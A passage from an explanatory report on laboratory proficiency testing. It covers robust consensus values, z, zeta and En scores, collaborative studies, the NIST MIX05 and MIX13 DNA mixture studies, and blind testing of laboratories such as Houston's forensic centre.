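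The cheapest way to set the value used for scoring is to calculate it from the participants' own results, and for some tests this is the only way. The organiser takes the consensus of those results, after making sure that a few bad ones won't distort it.

### A robust average of eight results

Suppose the eight laboratories report these values, in micrograms per kilogram: A 96, B 107, C 101, D 93, E 102, F 148, G 99 and H 89. The ordinary mean is 104.4 and the standard deviation is 18.5. Without F, the standard deviation would be 6.0. F's result inflates the standard deviation so much that it is only 2.4 standard deviations from the mean, which does not look very alarming.

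A robust average limits the pull of extreme results, and nobody has to decide which ones to throw out. One common procedure is Algorithm A in ISO 13528:

1. Start with the median, here 100, and a rough standard deviation, which is 1.483 times the median distance from the median. That distance is 5.5, so the standard deviation is 8.2.
2. Move any result that is more than 1.5 standard deviations away from the average to that boundary. F's 148 becomes 112.2, and the others stay where they are.
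3. Take the mean of the adjusted results, 99.9. Take their standard deviation and multiply it by 1.134 to make up for the trimming, which gives 8.5.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new figures, and stop when the third significant figure no longer changes.

The calculation converges on a robust average of 100.0 and a robust standard deviation, s*, of 8.7, and would do so even if F had reported 1,480. According to ISO's draft, however, the procedure can break down when more than 20% of the results are outliers. In a group of eight laboratories, two outliers are enough to exceed that limit.

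The draft estimates the standard uncertainty of a consensus value as 1.25 s*/√p, where p is now the number of participants. Here that is 1.25 × 8.7/√8 ≈ 3.8. The factor of 1.25 is the ratio of a median's standard error to a mean's in a large normal sample. Algorithm A is usually more precise than a median, but the draft keeps 1.25 as a precaution because real results usually include some from a different population.

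The uncertainty of the organiser's value is negligible if it is below 0.3σpt, which is 3 here. At 3.8 it is too large to ignore, and some laboratories might get bad scores because the organiser's value was wrong. With the same spread of results, the organiser would need 14 participants to bring the uncertainty below 3.

The consensus also can't prove that F is wrong. If the other seven all used an acid that left a third of the lead undissolved, their results would be too low and F's 148 would be about right. The organiser therefore asks a national metrology institute to measure the flour by a method that dissolves all the lead. The institute finds 102, with a standard uncertainty of 1.5.

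The draft calls for an investigation if the consensus and the reference value differ by more than twice the uncertainty of the difference. That uncertainty is √(3.8² + 1.5²) ≈ 4.1, so the limit is about 8.2. The two values differ by only 2, so F's result is wrong and the others are roughly right. The check is fairly weak, because it would also have missed a shared bias of 6%. The organiser uses 102 as the assigned value.

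### How large an error to tolerate

The organiser set σpt at 10, but there were other ways to choose it. Many schemes use the robust standard deviation of the participants' own results, which was 8.7 in this round. This is simple and sometimes the only possibility, but it means that the laboratories' own results determine the standard used to score them. If all eight became twice as inaccurate next year, σpt would double and their scores would look the same as before, while at least one would still score poorly even if they all became excellent. With 20 participants, the observed standard deviation can also be about 30% too high or too low by chance, so a laboratory can't easily compare its scores between rounds.

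The Horwitz function gives a figure that doesn't depend on who takes part. The chemist William Horwitz found that the spread between laboratories depends mainly on the concentration, and much less on the substance or the method. In the version that ISO's draft gives, which includes a later modification by Michael Thompson, c is the concentration as a mass fraction (1 for a pure substance) and the expected standard deviation is:

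| Concentration c | Expected standard deviation between laboratories |
|---|---|
| Below 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.22c |
| From 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.138 | 0.02c^0.8495 |
| Above 0.138 | 0.01√c |

The function gives an expected relative standard deviation of about 4% for laboratories measuring something that makes up 1% of a sample, about 16% at one milligram per kilogram, and 22% for anything below 120 micrograms per kilogram. The flour contains 102 micrograms per kilogram, so σpt is about 22 micrograms per kilogram. Laboratory F, whose result is 45% too high, would then be just over two standard deviations too high. The function summarises what laboratories achieved in many past studies and doesn't take account of what a rice importer needs. These eight laboratories can clearly do better than the function predicts.

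To set σpt by fitness for purpose, the organiser starts with what the importer needs. Suppose buyers and the regulator agree that, near the legal limit of 100 micrograms per kilogram, the largest error they can tolerate is 30. Organisers usually require a laboratory to act when its error reaches three standard deviations, so σpt is 30/3 = 10 micrograms per kilogram. ISO prefers criteria that don't depend on the participants' results, and considers it especially valuable to choose σpt consistently, based on the end use. The main difficulty is agreeing on what the end use requires. When people can't agree, the organiser can set σpt from earlier rounds.

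If all participants use a standard method, the organiser can also calculate σpt from a collaborative study of that method, as σpt = √(σR² − σr²(1 − 1/m)), where σR is the method's reproducibility standard deviation, σr is its repeatability standard deviation and m is the number of measurements each participant averages. With the earlier figures of σR = 7 and σr = 1.6, and one measurement per participant, σpt is 7. Scoring with this σpt shows whether a laboratory does as well as the method allows, which may be better than the customer needs.

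### z, z′, zeta and En

The commonest score is z, the laboratory's deviation from the assigned value divided by σpt:

z = (result − assigned value)/σpt

A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable. A score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one of 3 or more in either direction is an action signal, meaning that the laboratory should find and correct the cause. Some organisers require action at 2. If competent laboratories' results have a standard deviation of σpt, about 5% of their scores will fall outside ±2 and 0.3% outside ±3. A competent laboratory that reports 20 substances in one round should therefore expect about one warning by chance.

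The z′ score is for rounds in which the assigned value is itself too uncertain to ignore:

z′ = (result − assigned value)/√(σpt² + u²)

Here u is the standard uncertainty of the assigned value. If the organiser had used the consensus of 100.0, with its uncertainty of 3.8, it would have divided by 10.7 instead of 10, and F's score would have dropped from 4.8 to 4.5. Using a z′ score makes the organiser less likely to flag a laboratory, but it doesn't make the assigned value more accurate.

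Neither score uses the laboratory's own statement of uncertainty. The zeta score does:

zeta = (result − assigned value)/√(laboratory's u² + assigned value's u²)

Organisers usually apply the limits of 2 and 3 to zeta as well. The En score has the same form but a limit of 1, and it uses expanded uncertainties, the doubled figures that laboratories normally print after "±". When both uncertainties are doubled, En is half of zeta. Calibration schemes such as INTA's generally use En because calibration certificates already state an expanded uncertainty. Testing laboratories have been slower to adopt either score.

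The eight laboratories come out as follows, with an assigned value of 102 ± 3 (a standard uncertainty of 1.5) and a σpt of 10:

| Laboratory | Result | Stated standard uncertainty | z | Zeta | En |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 5.9 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 107 | 5.0 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| C | 101 | 4.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| D | 93 | 6.0 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| E | 102 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
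| F | 148 | 7.0 | +4.6 | +6.4 | +3.2 |
| G | 99 | 5.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| H | 89 | 1.6 | −1.3 | −5.9 | −3.0 |

Laboratory F fails on every score. H passes on z, because its error of 13 is within what the organiser tolerates, but it fails badly on zeta and En. H counted only the scatter between its repeat runs and ignored the lead that its acid leaves in the flour, so it reported 89 ± 3.2. An importer would conclude that the flour is safely under the limit of 100, but it contains 102. Laboratory A has a similar fault but included it in its uncertainty, so its result of 96 ± 12 correctly shows that the flour could be over or under the limit.

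The zeta score has the opposite weakness, because a laboratory can improve it by stating a larger uncertainty. If F had stated a standard uncertainty of 40, its zeta would have been 1.1. Organisers should therefore look at both z and zeta. ISO's draft also suggests querying any stated uncertainty that is smaller than the assigned value's uncertainty or more than 1.5 times s*. An uncertainty of 40 for F would be far above the upper limit of 13. H's uncertainty of 1.6 is just above the lower limit of 1.5, so this check would not have flagged it.

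Some organisers send each laboratory two similar items and draw a Youden plot, which shows each laboratory's result on one item against its result on the other. A laboratory with a consistent bias will tend to be high on both items or low on both, which puts its point near the diagonal but far from the centre. If a laboratory made a mistake on only one item, its point falls away from the diagonal.

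Scores from several rounds can reveal a bias too small to show in one. Laboratory A reads about 6% low, so its z is around −0.6 every time and it will probably never fail. But the draft treats six scores in a row on the same side of zero as a signal, and an unbiased laboratory would get such a run only once in 32 sets of six. With four rounds a year, Laboratory A would probably get this signal 15 months after its first score. The draft advises against replacing a chart of the scores with a running total, because the total could hide a fault that shows up with only one of the test items.

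### Tests whose answer is not a number

Many laboratories do work such as identifying a bacterium, detecting traces of peanut in flour, or grading a skin reaction as mild, moderate or severe. Z-scores are meaningless for these results, because nobody can average two species or say that the difference between mild and moderate equals the difference between moderate and severe. ISO's draft rules out means and standard deviations for all such results, including those with a natural order.

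The assigned value may come from the item's origin. For example, an organiser testing whether laboratories can authenticate wine can buy a bottle directly from a producer in the region. The value may also come from a reference material or a panel of experts. If the panel can't agree, the organiser should find another way to assign the value or leave the item out of the scoring. As a last resort, the organiser can use the participants' most common answer, and the report should then state what share of them gave it.

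The simplest scoring scheme gives a laboratory one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. Other schemes weight mistakes by how much harm they would do. In one of the draft's examples, a laboratory loses 1 point for naming the wrong microbe if the patient would get the same treatment, and 3 points if the treatment would be wrong. When the answer is a written interpretation, experts mark it without knowing who wrote it, using criteria they agreed on beforehand.

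A single yes-or-no item gives almost no evidence of competence, since a laboratory that guesses will be right half the time. Ten items are better, although a guesser would still get at least eight right in about one round out of 18. Suppose an organiser sends ten packets of flour, four without peanut and six with amounts from 1 to 50 milligrams per kilogram. Laboratory J misses the three weakest and gets everything else right. Laboratory K finds all six but also reports peanut in three of the clean packets. Both score 7 out of 10, but J needs a more sensitive method and K probably has a contamination problem. The organiser can see this difference only in the answers to individual items, which is a good reason to send laboratories those results as well as the total.

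### After a failed round

Laboratory F now has to explain its result of 148. Suppose it finds that an analyst diluted a calibration solution to two-thirds of its labelled strength, which made every result 50% too high. F didn't catch the error in its daily checks of control flour, because the same analyst had used the new solution to reset the control's expected value. The error also affects every customer whose sample F tested with that solution.

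The standards that accreditation bodies use to assess laboratories require them to deal with a failed round. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory whose monitoring results fall outside its criteria must act to avoid reporting incorrect results. If its work was faulty, it must consider the effect on earlier results, stop or repeat work where necessary, and tell customers or recall their reports if the fault is serious enough. It must also look for the cause and check that its remedy worked.

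ISO 15189, the standard for medical laboratories, is more specific about proficiency tests. Buchta, De la Salle and colleagues (2025) explain in *Behind the scenes of EQA* that the laboratory must judge whether a failure matters clinically. If it does, the laboratory must review the patients' results that the fault could have affected, consider amending them, and advise the doctors who use them. They add that the director must decide whether to stop testing until someone finds the cause, and whether to recheck every patient since the last acceptable round.

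Neither standard says that a laboratory loses its accreditation for failing a round. An assessor cares more about what the laboratory did next. Under the Singapore council's grades, laboratory F's bad solution would probably count as a significant nonconformity, because it seriously affected results. The assessor would have much stronger grounds to doubt F's competence if F had filed the score and done nothing about it.

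A failure may also have nothing to do with the laboratory's routine work. If one participant fails, the likely causes include mishandling the item or misreporting the result. If everyone with the same instrument fails, the cause may be a bad batch of reagent from the maker or an item that does not suit the instrument. A laboratory that changes a sound method because of an unsuitable item will make its customers' results worse, so it should check that a change is appropriate before making it.

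### What a good score leaves open

Rounds are infrequent. If F had made its weak solution the day after a quarterly round, it could have sent out wrong results for almost three months before the next packet arrived. Daily internal control is supposed to catch such faults, but it may miss them if it has the same error. Buchta and colleagues point out that many medical laboratories buy their control materials from the company that makes the test. If the company's calibration is wrong, the target values for the controls are wrong in the same way, so the control results look correct.

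Participants in a proficiency test can share a fault in this way too. When no reference method exists, organisers often compare each laboratory only with others that use the same kind of instrument. If the maker calibrated all those instruments 10% too high, the laboratories will agree with one another and get excellent scores. The formula 1.25 s*/√p does not detect this error, because it measures only how closely the participants agree. With 200 participants, the calculated uncertainty would be very small even though the consensus was 10% too high.

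The items are also often easier than real samples. The organiser has ground and mixed the flour so that every packet is alike, whereas an importer's laboratory may have to take a fair sample from several tonnes of rice in sacks. A scheme can include sampling, but one that posts packets of flour doesn't test it. In medicine, a sample that the organiser has dried or stabilised for the post may react differently from fresh blood in some instruments, and then a laboratory's score doesn't show how well it measures patients' samples. Unless the organiser has tested for this difference, a pass is hard to interpret.

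Participants also normally know which sample is the test. Because no one supervises the work, a laboratory could give the sample to its best analyst and run it five times, which only a blind test can rule out.

Even an honest failure doesn't show who is to blame. Laboratory H's result was 13% low because its acid left some of the lead in the residue. The laboratory may have chosen the acid carelessly, or it may have followed a published method exactly. If it followed the method, retraining its staff would not help, and every other laboratory that uses the method is probably reporting too little lead.

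## Evidence from collaborative studies: is it the laboratory or the method?

Finding out whether the missing lead is due to Laboratory H or its method requires several laboratories to test the same flour using the same written method. This is called a collaborative study and is used to evaluate the method, whereas a proficiency test is used to evaluate the participating laboratories, which often choose their own methods.

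Two standards, ISO 5725 and ASTM E691, explain how to run a collaborative study. Part 2 of ISO 5725 covers the basic design. The third edition of that part, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), replaced the 2019 text but mainly corrected typing errors, subscripts and references. ASTM, the American standards organisation, requires every test method it publishes to include a statement of repeatability and reproducibility.

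### Splitting the variance

The organiser sends each laboratory the written method and portions from the same batch of each material, usually at several concentrations. Each laboratory measures each material the same number of times. The 2019 text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2021), calls for one operator to make the repeat measurements on one instrument, within a short time and normally without recalibrating it. An operator who remembers the first result may nudge the second towards it, so the organiser can code the portions to hide which are repeats.

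The analysis treats each result as the sum of three parts:

y = m + B + e

Here y is one result, m is the general mean for that material, B is the laboratory effect (how far that laboratory's average lies from m), and e is the random error of a single measurement. B stays the same from one repeat to the next within a laboratory, so repeats differ only because of e. Differences between laboratory averages come mostly from B.

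Suppose H and three other laboratories all follow H's published method on the proficiency test flour, which contains 102 micrograms of lead per kilogram. Each measures it twice (the numbers are invented):

| Laboratory | First result | Second result | Difference | Average | Average minus general mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 88 | 90 | 2 | 89 | −6 |
| V | 95 | 97 | 2 | 96 | +1 |
| W | 101 | 103 | 2 | 102 | +7 |
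| X | 91 | 95 | 4 | 93 | −2 |

The general mean is 95. When every laboratory reports two results, the calculation is short:

1. Square the differences, add them up and divide by twice the number of laboratories. This gives the repeatability variance, sr² = (4 + 4 + 4 + 16)/8 = 3.5, so the repeatability standard deviation sr is about 1.9.
2. Find the variance of the four averages, (36 + 1 + 49 + 4)/3 = 30. An average of two results still contains half the random variance of a single result, so subtract that half. The between-laboratory variance is sL² = 30 − 3.5/2 = 28.25.
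3. Add the two variances. The reproducibility variance is sR² = sL² + sr² = 31.75, so the reproducibility standard deviation sR is about 5.6.

Differences between laboratories make up 89% of the total variance. Single results from two such laboratories will be within about 16 of each other 95% of the time. If each laboratory averaged a hundred measurements, that figure would fall only to about 15. Finding out what the laboratories do differently would be more useful than taking more measurements. Perhaps the method is to heat the flour "until dissolved", and laboratory H stops after twenty minutes while laboratory W waits two hours.

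The study also helps to explain why H's average of 89 is 13 too low. The average for the four laboratories is 7 too low, which suggests a fault in the method, and H is a further 6 below that average. Better training at H might correct the 6, but correcting the 7 would require a change to the method.

Four laboratories are too few to be sure of this. The general mean has a standard error of √(30/4) ≈ 2.7, and with so few laboratories a shortfall of 7 isn't quite statistically significant at the 5% level. The spread is even less certain. The laboratory averages have a standard deviation of 5.5, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 20. With 15 laboratories, the range would be about 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimate.

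### Outliers and what to do with them

One careless laboratory can make a good method look bad, so a statistician checks for outliers before publishing the figures. Cochran's test checks for a laboratory whose repeats are unusually scattered by dividing the largest within-laboratory variance by the sum of them all. For X this gives 8/14 ≈ 0.57, below the 5% critical value of 0.91. Grubbs' test checks for an unusual average. W's average is furthest from the general mean, at 7/5.5 ≈ 1.3 standard deviations, below the critical value of 1.48. Neither test finds an outlier, so the spread looks more like a problem with the method's instructions than the fault of one laboratory.

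If a laboratory exceeds the critical value, the statistician first looks for a copying mistake, a wrong calculation or a mixed-up sample. If there is no such explanation, under the 2019 text the statistician keeps results between the 5% and 1% critical values and normally discards those beyond the 1% value. Repeat results that agree unusually closely may also deserve checking, because the laboratory may have better equipment or may have misapplied the method.

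Discarding results makes the method look more precise than it is. IUPAC therefore recommends rejecting no more than two ninths of the data for any material. In an older edition of E691, ASTM warned against "excessively sanitized data" for a similar reason. If an organiser recruits only the best laboratories, or drops the laboratories whose results disagree with theirs, the published reproducibility won't apply to the ordinary laboratory that an importer is likely to use.

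### Why the method should come first

ASTM considers a well-developed method essential before a collaborative study begins. It recommends first running a ruggedness test, deliberately varying the conditions to see which ones need tighter control. ASTM also cautions that the design of a collaborative study may not be the best one for evaluating individual laboratories. The study mainly produces a figure for how much competent laboratories' results will differ when they all follow the method. Anyone judging laboratories by their use of that method needs this figure to know what to expect of them.

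Suppose a regulator skips the collaborative study and starts a proficiency test for a new method. It sets the standard deviation for scoring at 10, but the instructions are so vague that results from careful laboratories have a standard deviation of 20. Even if the method has no bias, about 13% of careful laboratories will have a z-score of 3 or more in either direction. They will search for faults they don't have, and some will change procedures that were working.

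The regulator could avoid this by scoring laboratories against the spread of their own results. But then a laboratory that reports 65 for flour containing 100 would pass, and nobody would have a reason to fix the method.

A proficiency test can be useful without a prior study of the method if the organiser knows the true value and how large an error the customer can tolerate. An importer who learns that a laboratory's result is 40% too low should stop relying on it, whatever the cause. But the organiser can't conclude that the laboratory's staff are incompetent, because the method may be at fault. Similarly, when two AI evaluators use different prompts and tools and disagree about a model, a reader can't conclude that either evaluator is incompetent.

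### DNA mixtures: MIX05

Forensic DNA analysis is an example of laboratories working without a common method. NIST ran two interlaboratory studies of DNA mixtures, MIX05 (2005) and MIX13 (2013). *NIST interlaboratory studies involving DNA mixtures (MIX05 and MIX13)* (Butler, Kline and Coble, 2018) describes both in detail.

A forensic DNA profile lists a person's genetic variants (alleles) at a dozen or more places in the genome (loci). Most people have one or two different alleles at each locus. The instrument draws a chart with a peak for each allele, and more DNA produces taller peaks. A mixture of two people's DNA can produce up to four peaks at a locus, or fewer if they share alleles. Small peaks may be artefacts, and the alleles of someone who left very little DNA may not appear. Laboratories therefore set thresholds for ignoring a peak or treating it with caution.

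NIST sent the laboratories computer files of these charts instead of DNA samples, so differences in instruments and sample handling couldn't affect the results. Because NIST asked the laboratories to use their own protocols, the studies didn't follow the ISO 5725 design, and a difference between two laboratories could come from their protocols or from how well their analysts applied them.

In MIX05, 94 laboratories enrolled and 69 returned results. They received four mixtures, each from one man and one woman, that imitated evidence from sexual assaults. They also received the woman's profile and had to work out the man's. Almost all succeeded when the man had contributed three quarters of the DNA and shared few alleles with the woman.

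When he had contributed only a quarter of the DNA and shared more alleles, the laboratories disagreed widely about the strength of the evidence. Butler, Kline and Coble compare seven laboratories that interpreted the same data and reported figures from about 1 in 435,000 to 1 in 1.2 quadrillion (10¹⁵). The laboratory with the strongest figure used a low threshold and correctly worked out all 13 loci. Another used a threshold twice as high, fully worked out only two loci, and reported 1 in 930,000. Six of the seven laboratories, including those with the strongest and weakest figures, reportedly held accreditation from ASCLD/LAB, a US accreditation body for crime laboratories.

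### MIX13 and the ski mask

For MIX13, NIST recruited 108 laboratories from 46 US states, the federal government and Canada, and sent them five mixtures with case stories and the profiles of possible suspects. In the fourth case, NIST specified the thresholds to see whether this would make the results agree. The laboratories still disagreed, partly because their protocols treated doubtful peaks differently. Butler, Kline and Coble examined 61 reports that used the same type of statistic and found four treatments of one ambiguous locus. About 19% left it out, 38% counted the visible allele and allowed for an unseen partner, 35% settled on one pair of alleles, and 8% added up the possible pairs.

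Some laboratories also made mistakes of their own. One reported a figure of 1 in 400 quintillion, which is nearly what an unmixed sample from the suspect would give. It may have calculated this from the suspect's profile instead of the evidence.

The fifth case was the hardest. In the scenario, police had found a ski mask near a bank robbery and had three suspects, 5A, 5B and 5C. NIST mixed equal amounts of DNA from four people, including 5A and 5B, chosen so that no locus had more than four alleles. The mask could therefore have had as few as two wearers, judging by the allele count alone. The correct answer was to exclude 5C, whose profile was invented but shared alleles with the four real contributors.

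The table gives the laboratories' conclusions about 5C, along with those of individual analysts at three laboratories:

| Who interpreted the mixture | Included 5C | Excluded 5C | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 laboratories | 74 | 7 | 27 |
| 8 analysts at one laboratory | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 analysts at another | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 25 analysts at a third | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Of the 74 laboratories that wrongly included 5C, 70 used a statistic called the combined probability of inclusion (CPI). It estimates the share of the population whose alleles all appear in the mixture. If the peaks at a locus cover 60% of the alleles in the population, a random person has a 36% chance of fitting there (0.6²). Ten such loci give a figure of about 1 in 27,000. The calculation does not use peak heights or the number of contributors, and anyone who fits at the same loci gets the same figure. The laboratories'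 figures for 5C ranged from 1 in 9 to 1 in 344,000 and were almost always identical to those for 5A and 5B, so a jury would have heard equally strong evidence against all three.

These laboratories mostly worked within accepted practice. None concluded that the mask had only two wearers, and they typically reported there might be more. But their rule allowed an inclusion with a CPI figure as long as the peaks were above the threshold. The eight analysts who all included 5C also reported the same figure, so following their protocol more strictly would not have helped. If NIST had run the case as a proficiency test and taken the most common answer as correct, it would have failed the seven laboratories that were right.

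Part of the disagreement comes from the laboratories themselves. Ten analysts using nominally the same protocol reached three different conclusions, which suggests that their training was inconsistent or the protocol was vague. The 25 analysts who agreed worked at a laboratory that Butler, Kline and Coble praise for its training and technical leadership.

DNA laboratories did much better on ordinary proficiency tests. *Study of CTS DNA Proficiency Tests with Regard to DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Bille, Coble and colleagues, 2022) cites a draft NIST review's count of 98 wrong answers among 110,408 possible responses, fewer than one in a thousand. The most likely reason is that the test items were much easier than the ski mask. An analyst can pass easy rounds for years without anyone learning how well the protocol works on a mixture of DNA from four people.

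### The dispute over MIX13

In *The Dangers of DNA Testing*, a *New York Times* article of September 2018, the biologist Greg Hampikian accused the researchers of playing down their own results. He had heard the results at a talk in 2014, but the paper didn't appear until August 2018, and neither its title nor its abstract mentioned the 74 laboratories. Most judges won't let a witness cite unpublished slides. According to Horn's *U.S. Government Lab Withheld Groundbreaking Study for 5 Years*, a judge had already refused to admit the slides on this study in a case on which Hampikian was advising. Hampikian also objected to the paper's disclaimers, including its warning against broad claims of "poor performance", and urged laboratories to re-examine old cases with newer software.

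A month before the article, NIST had said in *MIX13 Interlaboratory Study on DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2018) that it hadn't designed the study to measure laboratories' performance rigorously, and that some participants had skipped the second analyst's review that a real case would get. It added that a summary had been on its website since 2014. Butler told *Forensic Magazine*, in remarks that Horn quotes, that the team had built the ski mask case to show that "CPI can falsely include people".

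The figure of 74 out of 108 comes from one deliberately difficult mixture with an invented suspect, so NIST is right that it isn't an error rate for casework. Hampikian's example of a man who spent nearly four years in prison after a laboratory swapped two tubes isn't relevant, because MIX13 participants never handled tubes. But a second reviewer who followed the same rule would probably have approved the same inclusion. MIX13 is good evidence that a widely accepted method could implicate an innocent person, and defendants could have used that evidence in court years earlier.

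Hampikian's preferred remedy, probabilistic genotyping software, models peak heights and missing alleles instead of relying on fixed thresholds. The one MIX13 laboratory that used such a program on the ski mask correctly excluded 5C. Hampikian has worked with the company that makes the program. But laboratories can disagree even when they use the same software. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* describes an exercise in which participants analysed the same mixture with the program LRmix. Their results ranged from 2,600 to 320 trillion, mainly because they chose different settings.

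A written method for such software would therefore have to specify the settings as well as the program. According to slides by Butler (2018), the organisers of another exercise with LRmix gave 18 laboratories structured training and reported that the laboratories' results became uniform. The mixtures in that exercise had only two contributors, so the training may not work as well on a mixture like the ski mask one.

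## Evidence from blind tests, laboratory records and failures

The DNA laboratories with almost perfect proficiency test scores knew which samples were tests, so their scores may not reflect their routine work. The rice importer needs to know how well a laboratory tests an ordinary bag of flour on a busy day. Blind proficiency tests, in which the organiser disguises the test item as routine work, give the most direct evidence of this. Comparisons of many laboratories' scores and the histories of laboratories whose results turned out to be wrong give some further evidence.

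### Lead in blood

*Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) compared open and blind tests of the same laboratories, using blood from the same batches. The state laboratories of New York and Wisconsin supplied up to 72 batches, and up to 42 certified clinical laboratories took part. Each laboratory received some portions openly from the proficiency test provider and others disguised as patient specimens. A result was acceptable if it was within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10% of the target, whichever was greater.

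The laboratories reported unacceptable results for 4.5% of the open samples and 17.7% of the blind ones. In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently on open and blind samples. For six of the 13, the drop might not have been enough to fail them under the federal rules. The other seven passed on the open samples but failed on the blind ones, with less than the required 80% of results acceptable. Two of those seven had discrepancies large enough to call for further investigation.

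Parsons and colleagues conclude that about 60% of clinical laboratories make special efforts on open samples, but that most of the differences are clinically insignificant. That is only partly reassuring, because almost a third of the laboratories in the first phase would have failed if the blind samples had counted.

A special effort may be as simple as running the proficiency sample twice and reporting the average. Suppose a laboratory has no bias, and its single results have a standard deviation of 3 against a tolerance of ±4 (invented numbers). About 18% of its single results will be unacceptable, including those for patients, whose blood it runs once. Averaging two runs lowers the rate to 6%, and averaging three lowers it to 2%. Duplicate runs could therefore produce a gap about as large as the one in the study, even with the same analyst and instrument.

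### Lead in dust and paint

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes a similar experiment, a pilot study the agency ran with laboratories that test samples from homes for lead. EPA recognises these laboratories only if they have passed both an audit by an accreditation organisation and an open proficiency test, so every participant already had the two main kinds of evidence that customers rely on.

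EPA's contractors recruited twelve customers of these laboratories, mostly inspectors who collect dust wipes and paint chips. The customers slipped test samples in with their next ordinary samples, in three rounds over about three months. The test samples came from the same batches of material as a recent open round, which all the participating laboratories had passed. In the blind rounds, 29 of the 257 results (11%) fell outside the open round's limits, which were three standard deviations either side of the target. If the laboratories had worked as consistently as in the open round, fewer than one result should have fallen outside.

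In the blind rounds, the dust results varied about twice as much as in the open round, even after the analysts removed extreme values. For the wipes with less lead, the standard deviation was 10 micrograms in the open round and between 20 and 25 in the blind ones. Without extreme values, the paint results varied about as much as they had in the open round.

Handling probably doesn't explain the failures among the blind samples, although these went through an extra transfer into the customers' own containers and an extra journey. Spilled lead should have lowered the average, which stayed close to the target. The small size of the open round is a stronger objection. Each laboratory had measured only one sample of each type in that round, about 31 results in all. If 11% of results are independently unacceptable, a group of 31 will contain no failures about 2% of the time. A clean open round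 is somewhat more likely than that because the failures were concentrated in a few laboratories (three of the ten that tested paint produced all 11 of the bad paint results). The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on less data than the blood study.

Some of the extreme values came from laboratories reporting invalid amounts. EPA rightly kept these values in one version of its analysis, because an inspector who received one would have used it to decide whether a home was contaminated.

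### How laboratories treat a known test

*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, describes a much earlier study by the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) that found the same pattern. Most laboratories had perfect scores on open samples but scored at least 27 percentage points lower on blind ones. They had given the open samples to their most experienced staff, analysed them repeatedly or sent them to another laboratory.

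In 1985, Hansen, Caudill and Boone published a CDC study of thirteen laboratories that tested urine for methadone clinics. Some laboratories failed to detect certain drugs in any of the disguised samples that contained them. Results from open tests were much better. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported accuracy of 90% to 95% in the open schemes of two professional bodies, though only about half of the country's drug-screening laboratories had enrolled.

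Sending the sample to another laboratory is the most serious of these practices, because the score then reflects that laboratory's work. Under the US Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, a laboratory must test proficiency samples in the same way as patients' samples. It must not discuss its results with other participants before the deadline or send the samples elsewhere for analysis. The law originally required the government to punish an intentional referral by revoking the laboratory's certificate for at least a year and banning its owner and operator from running any laboratory for two years.

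The first and last of these rules can conflict. Many hospital laboratories automatically send samples with unusual results to a larger laboratory for confirmation. If a technician handles such a proficiency sample like a patient's, it goes to the larger laboratory too, and the hospital breaks the law without trying to cheat. Congress responded with the Taking Essential Steps for Testing (TEST) Act of 2012, which let the government choose lesser penalties.

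The certificate at stake is a federal licence to test patients' samples, not accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025. Many of the laboratories are also accredited by private bodies that inspect under the federal rules. A proficiency test score can't reveal that a laboratory referred its samples to another, because the second laboratory's answer is likely to be right. Inspectors can find referrals in the shipping records, and a laboratory that receives another's proficiency samples has to tell the government.

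Organisers have a better chance of spotting collusion. If two laboratories work independently, their results have a standard deviation of 10, and both round to whole numbers, they will report the same figure for a given item about 3% of the time. They will match on all five items in about one round in 56 million. Laboratories with identical instruments will match more often, but a full set of identical results would still be reason to contact them.

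### Houston's disguised cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center works mainly for the city's police and holds accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025. In September 2015 it began putting fake cases into its workflow, starting with four blood samples. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the programme. A quality division makes up the cases and judges the results. It is separate from the testing sections and reports directly to senior management.

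To fake a drunk-driving case, the division buys tubes of blood with a known alcohol content, removes the supplier's labels and packs the tubes in the kit that the police use. It invents a driver with an online name generator and picks a street address from an online map. The case gets a genuine police case number from about the right date, and the request carries the name of a real officer who has agreed to this. The kit then goes through the police property room to get the right barcode and chain of custody, so that the analyst sees what looks like an ordinary tube in a rack of thirty.

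Making test samples for other sections takes more ingenuity. Staff volunteers handle crowbars and drink cans to leave fingerprints. The firearms manager fires guns into a water tank, but this leaves the bullets cleaner than those from real shootings, so she has also fired into other materials, including a cow's liver. For mobile phones, the division buys a cheap handset and asks acquaintances to call and text it until it has a believable history.

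By the end of 2018, the division had submitted 973 blind cases. Analysts had completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, according to Hundl and colleagues. The slides for the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) show roughly 350 blind items for 2025, including 156 in toxicology.

### What a perfect record proves

For a laboratory with no failures, one useful figure is the error rate at which it would have only a 5% chance of completing all its tests without a mistake. The calculation is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of tests, and for large n it is close to 3/n. Applied to the Houston figures, it gives:

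| Section | Blind cases completed | Spotted by analysts | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 0.8% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 1.0% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 2.8% |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | 8.4% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 11% |
| Forensic biology | 16 | 0 | 17% |
| Digital forensics | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Audio and video | 4 | 0 | 53% |

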